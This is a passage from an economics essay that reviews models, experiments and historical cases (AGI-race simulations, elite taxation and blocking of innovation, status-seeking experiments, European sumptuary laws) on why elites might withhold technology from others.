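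Nobody knows how strong these forces will be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3 to 24 months. Depending on the scenario, the gap tended to close in 20–24% of runs, while in 39–62% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer at the end. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

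These percentages don't measure how likely a decisive advantage is, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the technology gap's own growth. That range, from −0.30 to 0.50, produces an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of all draws, and about 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap included one. On that basis, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without one. If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, extreme gaps should therefore be rare, even if everything else in the model is right.

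Sytsma also tested what the follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. The strongest policy restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its technical progress. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A follower that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to refuse early, even when a deal is profitable, if the deal helps the leader more.

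That reason is about absolute gains only if the gap eventually harms the follower. Sytsma's equations track the gaps between the blocs but not their wealth, so they can't show whether the leader would lose by sharing. A bloc with a hundredth of the leader's income might still be richer than it is today, but it would be in a very weak position if the leader became hostile. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output. Sytsma separates this capacity to dominate from any intention to use it, which leaves open Powell's question of whether the leader would find force worthwhile.

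The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under human control. It has only two blocs, which is the case where relative gains matter most. It leaves out alliances, though several followers that pooled their hardware and research might catch up with a leader that none of them could match alone.

### Leads that decide later shares

A lead can also be valuable because it determines how much of something each person gets later. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies an economy in which households expect AI to replace all human labor at an uncertain date. When it does, each household receives a permanent share of the AI labor based on its wealth relative to the average at that moment.

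The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. The total amount of AI labor is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

Each household in this model wants only to consume more over its lifetime. It doesn't care about status, but it has to watch its relative wealth because that determines its later income. A household that gives away 10% of its wealth before AI arrives therefore also loses 10% of its future AI labor if λ is 1, 19% if λ is 2, and 34% if λ is 4.

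Maresca assumes that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when AI arrives, and takes the probable dates from two sets of forecasts. When λ is 1, households initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces. If wealth did not affect their shares of AI labor, they would at first consume more than the economy produces, because they expect to be much richer later. The one-year interest rate starts at about 10% on one set of forecasts and 16% on the other, compared with 3% when λ is 0. Rates are so high because only capital counts toward a household's share, so people who lend money instead of investing it want compensation for the AI labor they give up. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one or two percentage points to the interest rate.

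The households start with equal wealth and save equally, so all this saving leaves their shares unchanged, even though they consume less for years. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

Maresca admits that the savings rates are extreme and expects real people to respond less. The assumption that everyone has equal wealth is a bigger problem for the question of sharing, because it leaves the model without an elite. We can only guess from it how already rich households would treat poorer ones. The fixed supply of AI labor also makes the contest harsher than it might be in reality, where owners could build more hardware and run more AI systems.

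The competition in this model would end if λ were known to be 0, for example because a government had promised every household an AI worker to replace its own labor. It would also end once AI arrived and the shares were settled. People who valued being ahead for its own sake would keep competing in both cases.

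## Models in which elites want only income and power

An elite that does not care about being ahead should accept the deal in the worked example, because 150 is more than 100. It might still refuse in practice, because the example assumes the elite receives the extra 50. A new technology may enrich only its users, and may also enable them to take power from the old elite.

If a technology makes society as a whole richer, an elite that sets taxes should be able to let everyone use it, tax the gains and end up richer than before. A model in which elites want only income and power therefore needs a reason why an elite would not do this. One possible reason is that taxes capture too little of the gains. Another is that the elite expects to lose the power to tax.

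### When taxes miss the gains

Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, model an elite that owns capital, sets taxes and decides who may enter a business. When an innovation arrives that the elite did not expect, the elite decides whether to take it over and how many other producers to allow. Outsiders then copy the innovation if they can. Next, the elite sets a tax on it and receives some share of the revenue, and production comes last. Frieden and Silve solve the model backwards, so the elite's first decision takes into account who will copy the innovation and how much they will produce under each tax.

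The elite has four options. It can appropriate the innovation, which means running it and keeping the profits. It can let others use the innovation but tax or limit it. It can encourage others to use it by taxing it lightly or not at all. Or it can block it, for example with a tax so high that nobody can make a living from the innovation.

Besides tax revenue, the elite cares about income from the assets it already owns. An innovation that complements those assets, as fertilizer does a landowner's fields, raises their value, while a rival innovation lowers it. Factories, for example, draw workers off the land, so landowners have to pay higher wages to those who stay.

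Suppose the elite lives off its land, and an innovation would earn the people who run it a profit of 60. If the elite taxes this profit at 50%, half of these people move abroad, and the rest earn 30 and pay 15 in tax. At full scale, the innovation adds 20 to the elite's income from land if it is a complement and subtracts 20 if it is a rival; at half scale, it adds or subtracts 10. The table shows how much the elite's income changes under each policy.

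| | No tax | 50% tax, elite gets all the revenue | 50% tax, elite gets half the revenue | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | +20 | +25 | +17.5 | 0 |
| Rival | −20 | +5 | −2.5 | 0 |

An elite that receives all the tax revenue allows and taxes both the innovation that complements its property and the one that competes with it. An elite that receives only half, perhaps because the public insists on schools and roads, leaves the complementary innovation untaxed and blocks the competing one. Frieden and Silve find that, in general, the less an elite gets from taxes, the more it judges an innovation by its effect on the elite's own property. Forcing an elite to share tax revenue can therefore make it more hostile to some new technologies.

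An elite that could run the innovation itself would do better than in any of these cases. It would gain 80 from the complement and 40 even from the rival, because the profit of 60 exceeds the loss on land.

### Six features of an innovation

Six features determine the elite's choice in this model, including whether an innovation complements or rivals the elite's assets and how easily others can copy it. Ease of copying matters because an elite cannot take over something it doesn't know how to run. Frieden and Silve give the example of mining, where many developing countries at first let foreign companies extract their raw materials and taxed them, then nationalized the mines once local people had learned the business. The Suez and Panama canals followed a similar course.

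The elite's choice also depends on how much of the economy the innovation affects. Electricity changes nearly every business, while a better loom matters mainly to people who own looms or sell cloth. If the innovation in the example affected twice as much of the elite's land, even an elite that received all the revenue would leave the complement untaxed, because it would gain 40 without the tax and 35 with it. The elite would also block the rival, which would now cost it 5 after tax.

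A copper mine, unlike a bank, cannot move to another country when taxes rise. If nobody in the example could leave, the 50% tax would raise 30 instead of 15. An elite that received all the revenue would gain 10 from the rival instead of 5.

A business that hides from the tax collector still affects local prices, unlike one that leaves. Hiding is easier with a trade secret than with a canal. Suppose the 50% tax drives half the producers underground, where they carry on as before, instead of abroad. The elite then has no reason to lower the tax on the complement, since it collects 15 in tax and still gets the whole 20 from its land. But it can no longer block the rival. A ban would push every producer underground and cost the elite 20, while the tax would bring in 15 and reduce the loss to 5.

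The remaining feature is the cost of entry. When entry is cheap, many producers compete, their profits shrink and the elite can collect more in tax. An oil well costs so much that few firms can drill one, and those that do can keep high profits, so the elite has more to gain by taking over the business itself.

For the same reason, an elite that leaves an innovation to others wants as many producers as possible, but one that takes it over may want no competitors. Frieden and Silve find that an elite that takes over the innovation keeps competitors out when it receives little of the tax revenue and lets them in when it receives most of it, because taxing many competitors then earns it more than a monopoly would. A purely selfish elite might therefore give very wide access to a technology, as long as it can tax what other people earn with it.

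Frieden and Silve illustrate their model with cases, such as Argentine landowners who welcomed railways because the railways made it cheaper to export wheat and beef. They do not test it statistically, but they cite other studies that found more resistance to new technology in countries with narrower elites. The model can explain this, because a small group with similar assets will find more innovations to be rivals. But a narrow elite may also have more reason to fear for its power. An elite may prefer to deny innovators income that they could use to take over, even if the elite also loses by it. Frieden and Silve acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

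### Losing income or losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that lost income explains much resistance to new technology. People who would lose only income often lack the power to stop it. The Luddites, for example, were skilled weavers in England who opposed new textile machines but could not block them. People with that power could usually let the technology in and tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect blocking to come mainly from groups that have power and fear the technology will take it away.

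One example is a monopolist that also holds political power and faces a competitor with better technology. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power, it allows the new technology whenever taxing the competitor would bring in more than its old profits. But it may block the technology if letting the competitor in would weaken its hold on power, because it can collect the tax only while it rules.

This argument assumes that taxes work well, which Frieden and Silve question. Acemoglu later gave income a larger role. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) says elites may resist change because they lack the fiscal tools to recover what they lose, or because they fear its political effects. Both seem plausible. An elite that could tax everything would worry only about losing power, but few elites can tax everything, so most could lose income too.

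### When fear for power leads an elite to block

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who wants only income. The ruler taxes what citizens produce and gets nothing after losing power. New technology raises output, but it also causes upheaval that makes the ruler easier to replace. For example, it may enrich a competing group or cause unrest where the ruler has few troops. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

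For example, suppose an elite earns income only if it keeps power. Without a new technology, that income is 100 and the probability of keeping power is 0.95, so its expected income is 95. With the technology, the income rises to 140. If the probability of keeping power is then 0.7, the elite's expected income is 98 and it adopts the technology. If the probability is 0.6, its expected income is 84 and it blocks the technology. The break-even probability is about 0.68.

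This elite does not mind other people getting richer. It would be happy to see their incomes double if they could never replace it.

Whether an elite blocks change also depends on how secure it was beforehand. The next table applies Acemoglu and Robinson's formula to the example's 40% gain and assumes the change would wipe out five-sixths of the elite's advantage over its challengers.

| Elite's advantage over challengers | Chance of keeping power without change | Chance with change | Expected income without change | Expected income with change | Choice |
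|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 | 70 | adopt |
| Moderate | 0.95 | 0.64 | 95 | 90 | block |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 140 | adopt |

An elite with no advantage will probably fall if it does nothing, because citizens can replace it with someone who will adopt the technology. Adopting it first is the elite's best chance of survival. A very secure elite can adopt without risk. An elite with a moderate advantage is safe only as long as nothing changes, so it has the most to fear from change.

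Under this formula, an elite refuses a 40% gain only if change would destroy more than about three-quarters of its political advantage. For a 10% gain, the threshold is about a third. Elites should therefore accept big improvements more readily than small ones that are equally disruptive. But big improvements are probably more disruptive, so elites may not accept them more readily in practice.

An elite has more to lose if some of its income comes from old sources that the technology cannot improve. Suppose half of the original 100 came from dues that serfs owed their lords, which change would not affect. Change would then raise the elite's income only to 120, and the elite would need at least a 0.79 chance of keeping power to accept the change. Education has the opposite effect in the model, because skilled workers make new industries more productive, which gives the elite more to gain.

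A foreign threat can also persuade an elite to adopt. Suppose an enemy has a one-in-five chance of conquering the country if it stays backward, and the new technology would remove this danger. The elite then expects only 76 from blocking. It expects 84 from adopting even if its chance of surviving the upheaval at home is 0.6, so it adopts. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Japan's rulers turned to industry after an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Russia's after losing the Crimean War.

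Acemoglu and Robinson also use the model to explain other differences between nineteenth-century countries. Landed elites in Britain, and in Germany from about 1850, felt secure and did not oppose industry. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and held back factories and railways. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. They already knew how each elite had behaved when they judged how secure it was, which makes it easy to fit the model to the history.

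The British case is also weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British landowners accepted industrialization, even though they stood to lose income from it, because their power was safe. But they mention in their 2000 paper that British land income rose during the first half of the century. Landowners who cared only about income therefore had little reason to object at that time, however secure they felt.

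### Why the winners cannot buy the elite off

When the elite in the example blocks the technology, it gives up a 40% increase in income to avoid losing power. The people who might replace it could promise to pay it 30 if they take over. The elite has a 0.4 chance of losing power, so the promise is worth 12 to it. That would raise the value of adopting the technology from 84 to 96, just enough to persuade the elite. The new rulers would earn 140 and could easily afford the payment.

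But once the new rulers are in power, they have no reason to pay, and the old elite can no longer force them to. The elite foresees this and blocks the technology. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because nobody can hold one side to its promise later.

Paying the elite in advance would avoid the problem, and a payment of 12 would be enough here too. But the people who would gain from a technology often have little money until they can use it. The elite might also take the payment and block the technology anyway.

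Promises by elites can be just as hard to believe. In the lecture, Acemoglu describes rulers who face few limits on their power and can seize whatever others build. People invest less because they expect this seizure, so the rulers may end up poorer. Even a ruler who wanted only income could gain from losing the power to seize property. Acemoglu cites the argument that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–1689 helped the economy because parliamentary rule committed the government to repaying its loans.

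An elite can sometimes solve the problem by giving up control instead of promising money. Acemoglu argues that threatened elites extended the vote to make their promises credible. Institutions can also protect an elite that gives up some power. In Britain, the House of Lords helped protect landowners' interests long after industrialists had become rich. If the challengers in the example could offer a similar guarantee, the elite would have much less reason to block.

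A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the basic idea. The paper is named after the claim that, without obstacles to bargaining, people would agree on efficient policies whoever held power. Participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when they had to redistribute power to use them. But they could see the whole game and knew its rules. Real elites are much less sure what they would lose or who would replace them, so a guarantee that works in a laboratory might not reassure them.

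### Telling the four motives apart

Offering to replace an elite's lost income can show whether income is all it wants, but it is harder to tell a desire for power from a desire for status. Acemoglu and Robinson allow the benefits of ruling to include non-monetary ones, and the enjoyment of high status could be one of them. Their model would therefore also fit an elite that holds on to power for the status it brings.

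Whom an elite excludes is evidence of its motives. An elite protecting its power has little reason to exclude people too weak to threaten it. An elite seeking status may exclude them anyway, if they belong to its reference group. An elite worried about safety would exclude careless or malicious users, including any among its own members.

An elite's refusal to sell a technology shows a motive other than income only if the price offered would cover the sales it would lose to new competitors. Bearing a cost to keep the technology exclusive doesn't always show such a motive either, because a firm may lose money for years to protect a monopoly that it expects to pay off later. If the elite never expects to recover the cost, it must have some motive besides income, which could be status, power or safety.

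The firm in the earlier example says it won't publish its machine's design because the machine is dangerous. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make the machine harmless. If the firm still won't publish, safety was not its only reason. If it sells the design to the highest bidder, it was probably protecting its income. If it turns down even a bid that covers all its future profits, from a buyer who could never challenge it, status is the most likely explanation.

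The table shows what to expect from an elite with only one motive, so an elite with several may not match any single column.

| Test | Status | Income | Power | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the elite exclude? | People it compares itself with, even harmless ones | People who won't pay, and competitors | People who could challenge or replace it | People likely to cause harm, including members of the elite |
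| Can outsiders pay to get in? | No, or only a few | Yes, if the price covers lost profits | Only if they pose no threat | Only if they also meet safety conditions |
| Will the elite bear a lasting cost to exclude people? | Yes, if its lead is worth more to it | No | Yes, if its power is worth more to it | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |
| Does the limit end when the stated reason does? | No, it lasts while exclusion sets the elite apart | No, it lasts while exclusion is profitable | No, it lasts while sharing threatens its power | Yes |

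## Experiments and surveys on staying ahead of others

Elites seldom face a choice in which only their status is at stake. Experimenters can create one because they control what people stand to win or lose. If people will pay to be ahead of strangers when the lead brings them no money or influence, then status alone can motivate them. The amount they pay gives a rough estimate of the status weight.

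### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas and Madarász model the pleasure of exclusion directly. In their model, an object is worth what its owner gets from using it, plus a bonus if somebody else wants it more and can't have it. If the owner's own use is worth *v* and the keenest outsider would get *w* from the object, the owner values it at

*v* + *α*(*w* − *v*)

when *w* is larger than *v*, and at *v* otherwise. The number *α* measures the strength of the motive and runs from 0 to just under 1. Suppose the owner gets 10 from using the object and another person would get 30. At *α* = 0.5 the owner values it at 20, so the two can still agree on a price, but only one between 20 and 30 instead of between 10 and 30. As *α* approaches 1, the owner's valuation approaches 30 and there is almost nothing left to gain from a sale.

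The bonus applies to objects and attributes, not to money, so an elite with these preferences might give away wealth quite freely and still guard access to its technology. The bonus also depends only on how much the keenest excluded person wants the object. An owner could therefore share it with nearly everybody and keep the full bonus, as long as one person who badly wanted it was left out. Imas and Madarász admit that this assumption is extreme and that they made it for simplicity. In their more general version, the average excluded person's desire also counts, so sharing with more people can reduce the bonus.

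In the model, even a seller who cares only about income can gain by turning customers away. Suppose two customers each value a product at 2 and a third values it at 10. A seller who knows this can charge each customer their own valuation and earn 14. If *α* is 0.8, the seller earns more by refusing to serve the third customer, because the other two will then pay 8.4 each, or 16.8 in total. A company that rations invitations to a new product may therefore be exploiting its customers' desire for status without caring about status itself. This doesn't work if the excluded customer can easily buy the product from one of the others or get a close substitute from a competitor.

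Imas and Madarász tested the model in four experiments. In the first, 118 volunteers from a university pool had each earned $15 and could spend it on a T-shirt made for the study. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than the drawn price bought a shirt at that price, so people had no reason to misstate what the shirt was worth to them. There were enough shirts for everybody. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from bidding. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

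The second experiment was an auction of a single shirt, with 274 participants. Barring people at random raised the average bid by $0.78, a large increase given that the average across the whole experiment was $1.41. The remaining bidders faced less competition, which should have lowered their bids. In simulations based on these bids, barring one person in a group of four increased the seller's revenue from $1.70 to $4.04.

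In other sessions, Imas and Madarász barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. The winner then can't feel superior to an excluded person who wanted the shirt more, so their model predicts no bonus from exclusion. In a video from Chicago Booth, Imas says that the effect of exclusion completely went away. But in the published estimates, the difference between barring people at random and barring the least interested was statistically significant only in groups of six, not in groups of four or eight.

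The third experiment is more convincing. Each of 446 people online said how much they would pay for an art print if one, two or three other people faced a coin toss that might bar those people from buying it. Among participants who learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 when one person faced a toss to $4.35 when three did. In this group, 51% bid more as more people faced exclusion and 20% bid less. Participants who learned that the others wanted the print no more than they did were not willing to pay more as more people faced exclusion.

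In the last experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for a print if everyone could buy one and if only 60 of them could. The median rose from $4 to $6, but a seller would have profited from barring 40% of the customers only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. These results therefore suggest that a company whose software costs almost nothing to copy has little commercial reason to ration access.

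These experiments used a die or a coin to exclude people, so no participant chose to exclude anyone. Enjoying an exclusion imposed by chance is probably easier on the conscience than turning people away, and we can't tell how many participants would have barred the others if given the choice. In a follow-up with 150 people, Imas and Madarász found that those who paid more for exclusivity were no less altruistic or cooperative in other games, so an elite that is generous with money may still enjoy having what others lack.

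### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people destroy one another's money. Their 116 participants, mostly students, sat behind screens in groups of four and won money by betting. Two members of each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got extra money to bet with and a further gift afterwards. They ended up with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. All four could then pay between 2p and 25p for each pound of the others' money they wanted to "burn", although burning could not make anybody richer.

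Even so, 62.5% of the participants burned other people's money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. A higher price did not reduce the number of burners. When burning a pound of someone else's money costs 25p, it narrows the gap with that person by 75p, so it is worthwhile only for someone who minds each pound of the gap more than a third as much as losing a pound of their own. The excluded group in Tyssedal's last case would start a conflict if it minded the gap half that much. If people outside an elite feel as these burners did, their threats are quite believable.

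But dislike of being behind doesn't explain all of the burning. The disadvantaged players targeted others' gifts much more than their betting winnings, so they seem to have resented an unfair advantage more than a lead in itself. People might resent an elite less if they think it earned its position.

The advantaged players are the closest to an elite in this experiment, and few of them tried to keep the poorer players behind. Of the advantaged players who burned others, about 71% burned the richest of the other players at least as much as anyone poorer. Only about 15% burned the disadvantaged players at least as much as the other advantaged player. Some advantaged players burned others because they expected to be burned themselves, and one admitted to having "fried" the others first for this reason.

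The design may also have encouraged burning. Participants spent about ten minutes practicing it, and in the final stage they could either burn or do nothing. Some may have burned because that seemed to be the point of the exercise.

### Choosing between more and more than others

In the best-known survey on the subject, *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 and other people earn $25,000. In the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the lower income.

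On the ratio measure, a person makes that choice only if their status weight is above one third. In the worked example, the elite member refuses to share at any weight above 0.23, so half of these respondents, in that position, would have turned down the extra 50 to protect a tenfold lead.

That conclusion is too quick, because the respondents were also choosing whether to be ahead or behind. Someone who hates being behind, but doesn't care how far ahead they are, would also take the $50,000. The member in the example stays ahead whether or not they share, so someone with these preferences would share in that position. A news item from the University of Vermont on a later survey by Solnick suggests that many Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Such people wouldn't object to sharing until outsiders were about to catch up. In the decal experiment by Freer and colleagues, however,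 participants rarely stopped just past a rival.

The answers also depend on which good is involved. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post, quotes results from the 1998 survey and from one that Solnick and Hemenway published in 2005. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, meaning those for which people most often preferred having more than others to having more in absolute terms. Vacation time, health and safety were among the least positional. An elite that cares about status should therefore find it easier to share a vaccine than a drug that makes people cleverer, even if the vaccine helps recipients far more.

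In the 2005 survey, people made positional choices more often for public goods, such as neighborhood playgrounds, than for private ones. This is surprising, since a playground doesn't raise one resident above another. Perhaps people want their town to be ahead of other towns. Members of an elite might similarly take pride in their company's or country's lead, even when they gain little from it themselves.

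Solnick and Hemenway found in 2005 that income had no significant effect on the answers. If that is also true of people with very large fortunes, it counts against Keren's suggestion that people care more about standing as they get richer. But a general survey is unlikely to include many such people.

### Paying to make others richer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. In 1998 and 1999, they ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students. In the simplest games, one person chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In others, the stranger moved first and could turn down a division that was better for the chooser. Payoffs were counted in units, and 100 units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

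The table gives the chooser's payoff first and the stranger's second.

| Without helping | With helping | Had the stranger already cost the chooser money? | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | no | 73% |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | no | 33% |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | no | about 50% |
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | no | 69% |
| 400 / 200 | 400 / 400 | yes | 65% |
| 350 / 250 | 400 / 400 | yes | 97% |

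In the third row, about half the participants gave up 25 so that a stranger could have 350 more, although this left them far behind. These participants have a negative status weight in the formula for the elite's payoff, because they count other people's gains as a benefit to themselves.

The first two rows suggest that people with a lead are fairly willing to give it up but much less willing to fall behind. In both, the chooser starts ahead and can give up 100 so that the stranger gets 400. Nearly three-quarters did so when this would leave the two level, but only a third did when it would put the stranger ahead. The groups were small, with 22 and 36 people, and came from different cities. But people in the two cities answered the choice in the third row almost identically, so location probably doesn't explain the difference.

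The last row is the closest to the worked example. The chooser can take 350 and stay 100 ahead of the stranger, or take 400 and let the stranger have the same amount. Of 36 people, 35 took the 400, even though the stranger would have had to turn down a division that gave the chooser 1,000 for this choice to arise. On the ratio measure, anyone with a status weight above 0.28 would have taken the 350.

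This is hard to reconcile with the income survey, in which half the respondents chose as if their weight were above one third. One reason may be that the survey respondents could fall behind others, while these players could not. Another may be that the survey was hypothetical. When Charness and Rabin asked students in Barcelona about imaginary games, some answers suggested a greater dislike of unequal payoffs than the games played for money did. The choices made for money are probably the better guide to how an elite would act if it would stay ahead after sharing.

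In the fifth row, helping was free, but about a third of the choosers refused. A similar game with smaller sums had almost the same result. Some of these people may have been punishing the stranger, who had cost them at least 500 in one game and 875 in the other. But the stranger had also cost the chooser a great deal in the last row's game, where helping paid 50 and only one person refused. The games differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people who would withhold help out of spite, or to stay ahead, would share if sharing paid even a little.

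Charness and Rabin also had 36 people choose between getting 200 while a stranger got 800, and both getting nothing. Destroying the stranger's 800 meant giving up 200, or 0.25 per unit destroyed. That was the highest price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, but here nobody paid it. In two other games, the stranger could first turn down an equal split that would have given the chooser more, and still only about one chooser in ten destroyed the money. The unfair gifts in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, and people's fear that others would burn their money, probably explain much of the difference.

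Most of these participants were students, but other people show this kind of generosity too. In *Are people willing to pay for reduced inequality?*, Hill and Lloyd (2023) found that more than 80% of people in representative samples from England and the United States would pay extra for a product if the wages of those who made it were less unequal. The buyers' own position was not at stake, though, so this is better evidence that people value fairness than that they are indifferent to status.

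### Do elites choose differently?

Elites may care about different things from other people. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes an experiment by Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits that compared 208 students at Yale Law School with 309 Americans aged 40 or younger. Yale Law School has produced unusually many judges and politicians, so its students are a reasonable stand-in for a future elite.

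Participants divided money with an anonymous person, and the cost of giving varied. According to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, giving carried a charge of up to 90 cents in some trials, while in others keeping the money reduced the total. Suppose the other person receives only 50 cents for every dollar a participant gives up. A participant who wants equal payoffs will then give up a larger share of the money to make up for the loss, while one who wants the largest total will give up a smaller share because giving reduces that total.

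Almost 80% of the Yale students put the total first, compared with just under half of the general sample. About 60% of Berkeley undergraduates did so, according to Boston University. The Yale students were also more likely than the general sample to be purely selfish, even though Democrats among them outnumbered Republicans by more than ten to one.

Markovits told the Yale newspaper that this was "an eliteness effect", because highly educated people with incomes above $100,000 gave similar results. The experiment doesn't show what causes the effect. Belonging to an elite may change what people want, or people who care about total payoffs may be more likely to get into Yale.

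None of this implies that elites would withhold a technology for status. In the worked example, sharing raises the combined holdings of one member and one outsider from 110 to 210, so someone who cares about the total would share, and so would a purely selfish person. This experiment could not distinguish people who wanted to stay ahead from people who didn't care about the other person. Giving always left the participant with less, so both groups would have kept everything.

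The Yale results matter more when sharing reduces the total. If an elite had to give up 50 for outsiders to gain 30, someone focused on equality might agree, but someone focused on totals would not. People like the Yale students should therefore be more willing to spread a productive technology than to pay a tax that loses some of the money it transfers.

In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy ran similar experiments with people who had at least €1 million in the bank. These millionaires gave more to strangers on low incomes than participants in any earlier study of this kind. They were also more generous when the other person had to accept any offer than when that person could punish an unfair one.

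This difference may mean that the rich share most readily with people who have no power over them, which would fit models in which elites fear for their position. But it could arise simply because an offer that somebody can reject feels more like bargaining than giving. The sums were also tiny compared with the participants' wealth, so a millionaire who gave away the whole amount would stay almost exactly as far ahead as before. The gifts show generosity toward the poor, but they can't show whether the millionaires would accept a smaller lead.

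Technology founders are closer to the people who would decide whether to share AI. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs about their politics in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). They tended to favor redistribution, as American liberals do, but opposed regulation of business, as conservatives do. Few other economic elites combine these views.

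The founders were willing to share wealth but not control. A status-seeking elite should have the same preferences, as the models of giving suggested. So should an elite that wants to keep its power, and so should people who believe that regulation slows innovation and that taxes do less damage. The survey results fit all three explanations. The blog post on Solnick and Hemenway's work also quotes a study in which students of technology and natural sciences made fewer positional choices than students of economics, law and social sciences. If founders resemble the technology and science students they once were, a desire to be ahead of others is not the most obvious explanation for their preferences.

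### From T-shirts to powerful technologies

All of this evidence concerns small sums, hypothetical worlds or political opinions. None of the participants had to decide whether to release a technology that could make rivals rich or put those rivals in charge, and they might behave quite differently if they did.

Some evidence suggests that small choices in experiments reflect lasting preferences. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014) found in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* that how people trade off equality against total payoffs in the experiment predicts their political decisions, even after controlling for individual characteristics. Among the Yale students, those who cared more about total payoffs were more likely to enter the private sector after graduating, and those who cared more about equality were more likely to work for nonprofits. But the measure may not predict what someone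 would do with a monopoly.

Zizzo and Oswald considered whether larger stakes would have changed their results. They pointed to experiments in which people who could reject unfair offers behaved much the same with larger sums as with small ones. This suggests that the results would hold for ordinary amounts of money, but even the larger sums could not give anyone lasting power over the others.

Higher stakes could make status matter less or more. Refusing to share a valuable technology means giving up far more than 50 units in a game, and the games suggest that people give up a lead when they have to pay for it. But 50 units were worth 50 cents at Berkeley and bought a one-dollar lead over a stranger, whereas a founder's lead is public, may last for decades and may be a large part of how the founder sees themselves. Someone who already owns more than they can spend may also have little use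 for the wealth that sharing would bring.

The other people in the experiments were anonymous strangers, while elites seem to compare themselves mostly with one another. A founder who would happily see a million strangers get richer might feel very differently about one particular competitor. The first two rows of the table hint at this, since being overtaken even by a stranger cut generosity by more than half.

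Political surveys have the further problem that respondents don't have to act on their answers. A founder can support higher taxes in a survey without paying anything, and if the taxes came in, every other rich person would pay them too. AI executives' pledges to share their wealth are similarly hard to judge until the money is due.

A better test would offer founders a real contract to license a technology to a competitor, on terms that would make them richer but let the competitor catch up. Founders who declined would keep their lead. If the terms ruled out the other three motives, and many founders accepted when the licensee was a stranger but declined when it was a rival they knew, it would be hard to dismiss status as the reason.

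## Historical cases in which elites withheld

Past rulers and slaveholders had much more at stake than a T-shirt or a few units of money when they decided what others could have. Their decisions were not experiments designed to isolate one motive, so we have to infer their motives from whom they excluded, what they gave up to do so, and when they stopped.

### Laws about who could wear what

In 1483, English law reserved cloth of gold and purple silk for the royal family. Sumptuary laws like this one restricted clothing by rank, and many also limited spending on weddings and baptisms. Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 of them from across Europe between 1100 and 1850. The earliest medieval law they found is from Genoa in 1157. Governments passed many more in the late Middle Ages, kept passing them through the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and then passed fewer.

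Laws against luxurious clothing typically let the highest ranks wear what they forbade to people below. Lawmakers said that luxury was sinful, that it led to crime, and that people who spent their money on silk could not pay taxes with it. But these would be reasons to restrict everyone, and above all the rich, who spent the most. Nuremberg's lawmakers were more candid in a 1657 ordinance, complaining that "the different classes are barely to be known apart".

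In Desierto and Koyama's model, an elite and commoners both buy ordinary goods and status goods, such as fine clothes. The elite cares about the gap between its own status goods and the commoners'. It can widen the gap by buying more or by passing a law that limits what commoners may buy. Enforcing the law costs more money when commoners wear more forbidden clothing. Commoners weigh the pleasure of wearing it against the risk of a fine.

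Suppose a law limits commoners to 2 units of finery, enforcement costs the elite the equivalent of 1 unit, and commoners who disobey expect to lose the equivalent of 5. If commoners can afford only 1 unit, the elite doesn't need a law. If they can afford 6, they would gain 4 by disobeying but expect to lose 5, so they obey, and the elite protects 4 units of its lead at a cost of 1. If they can afford 12, they would gain 10 by disobeying, so they ignore the law, and the elite would do better to spend the enforcement money on its own clothes. The number of laws should therefore rise with incomes at first and later fall.

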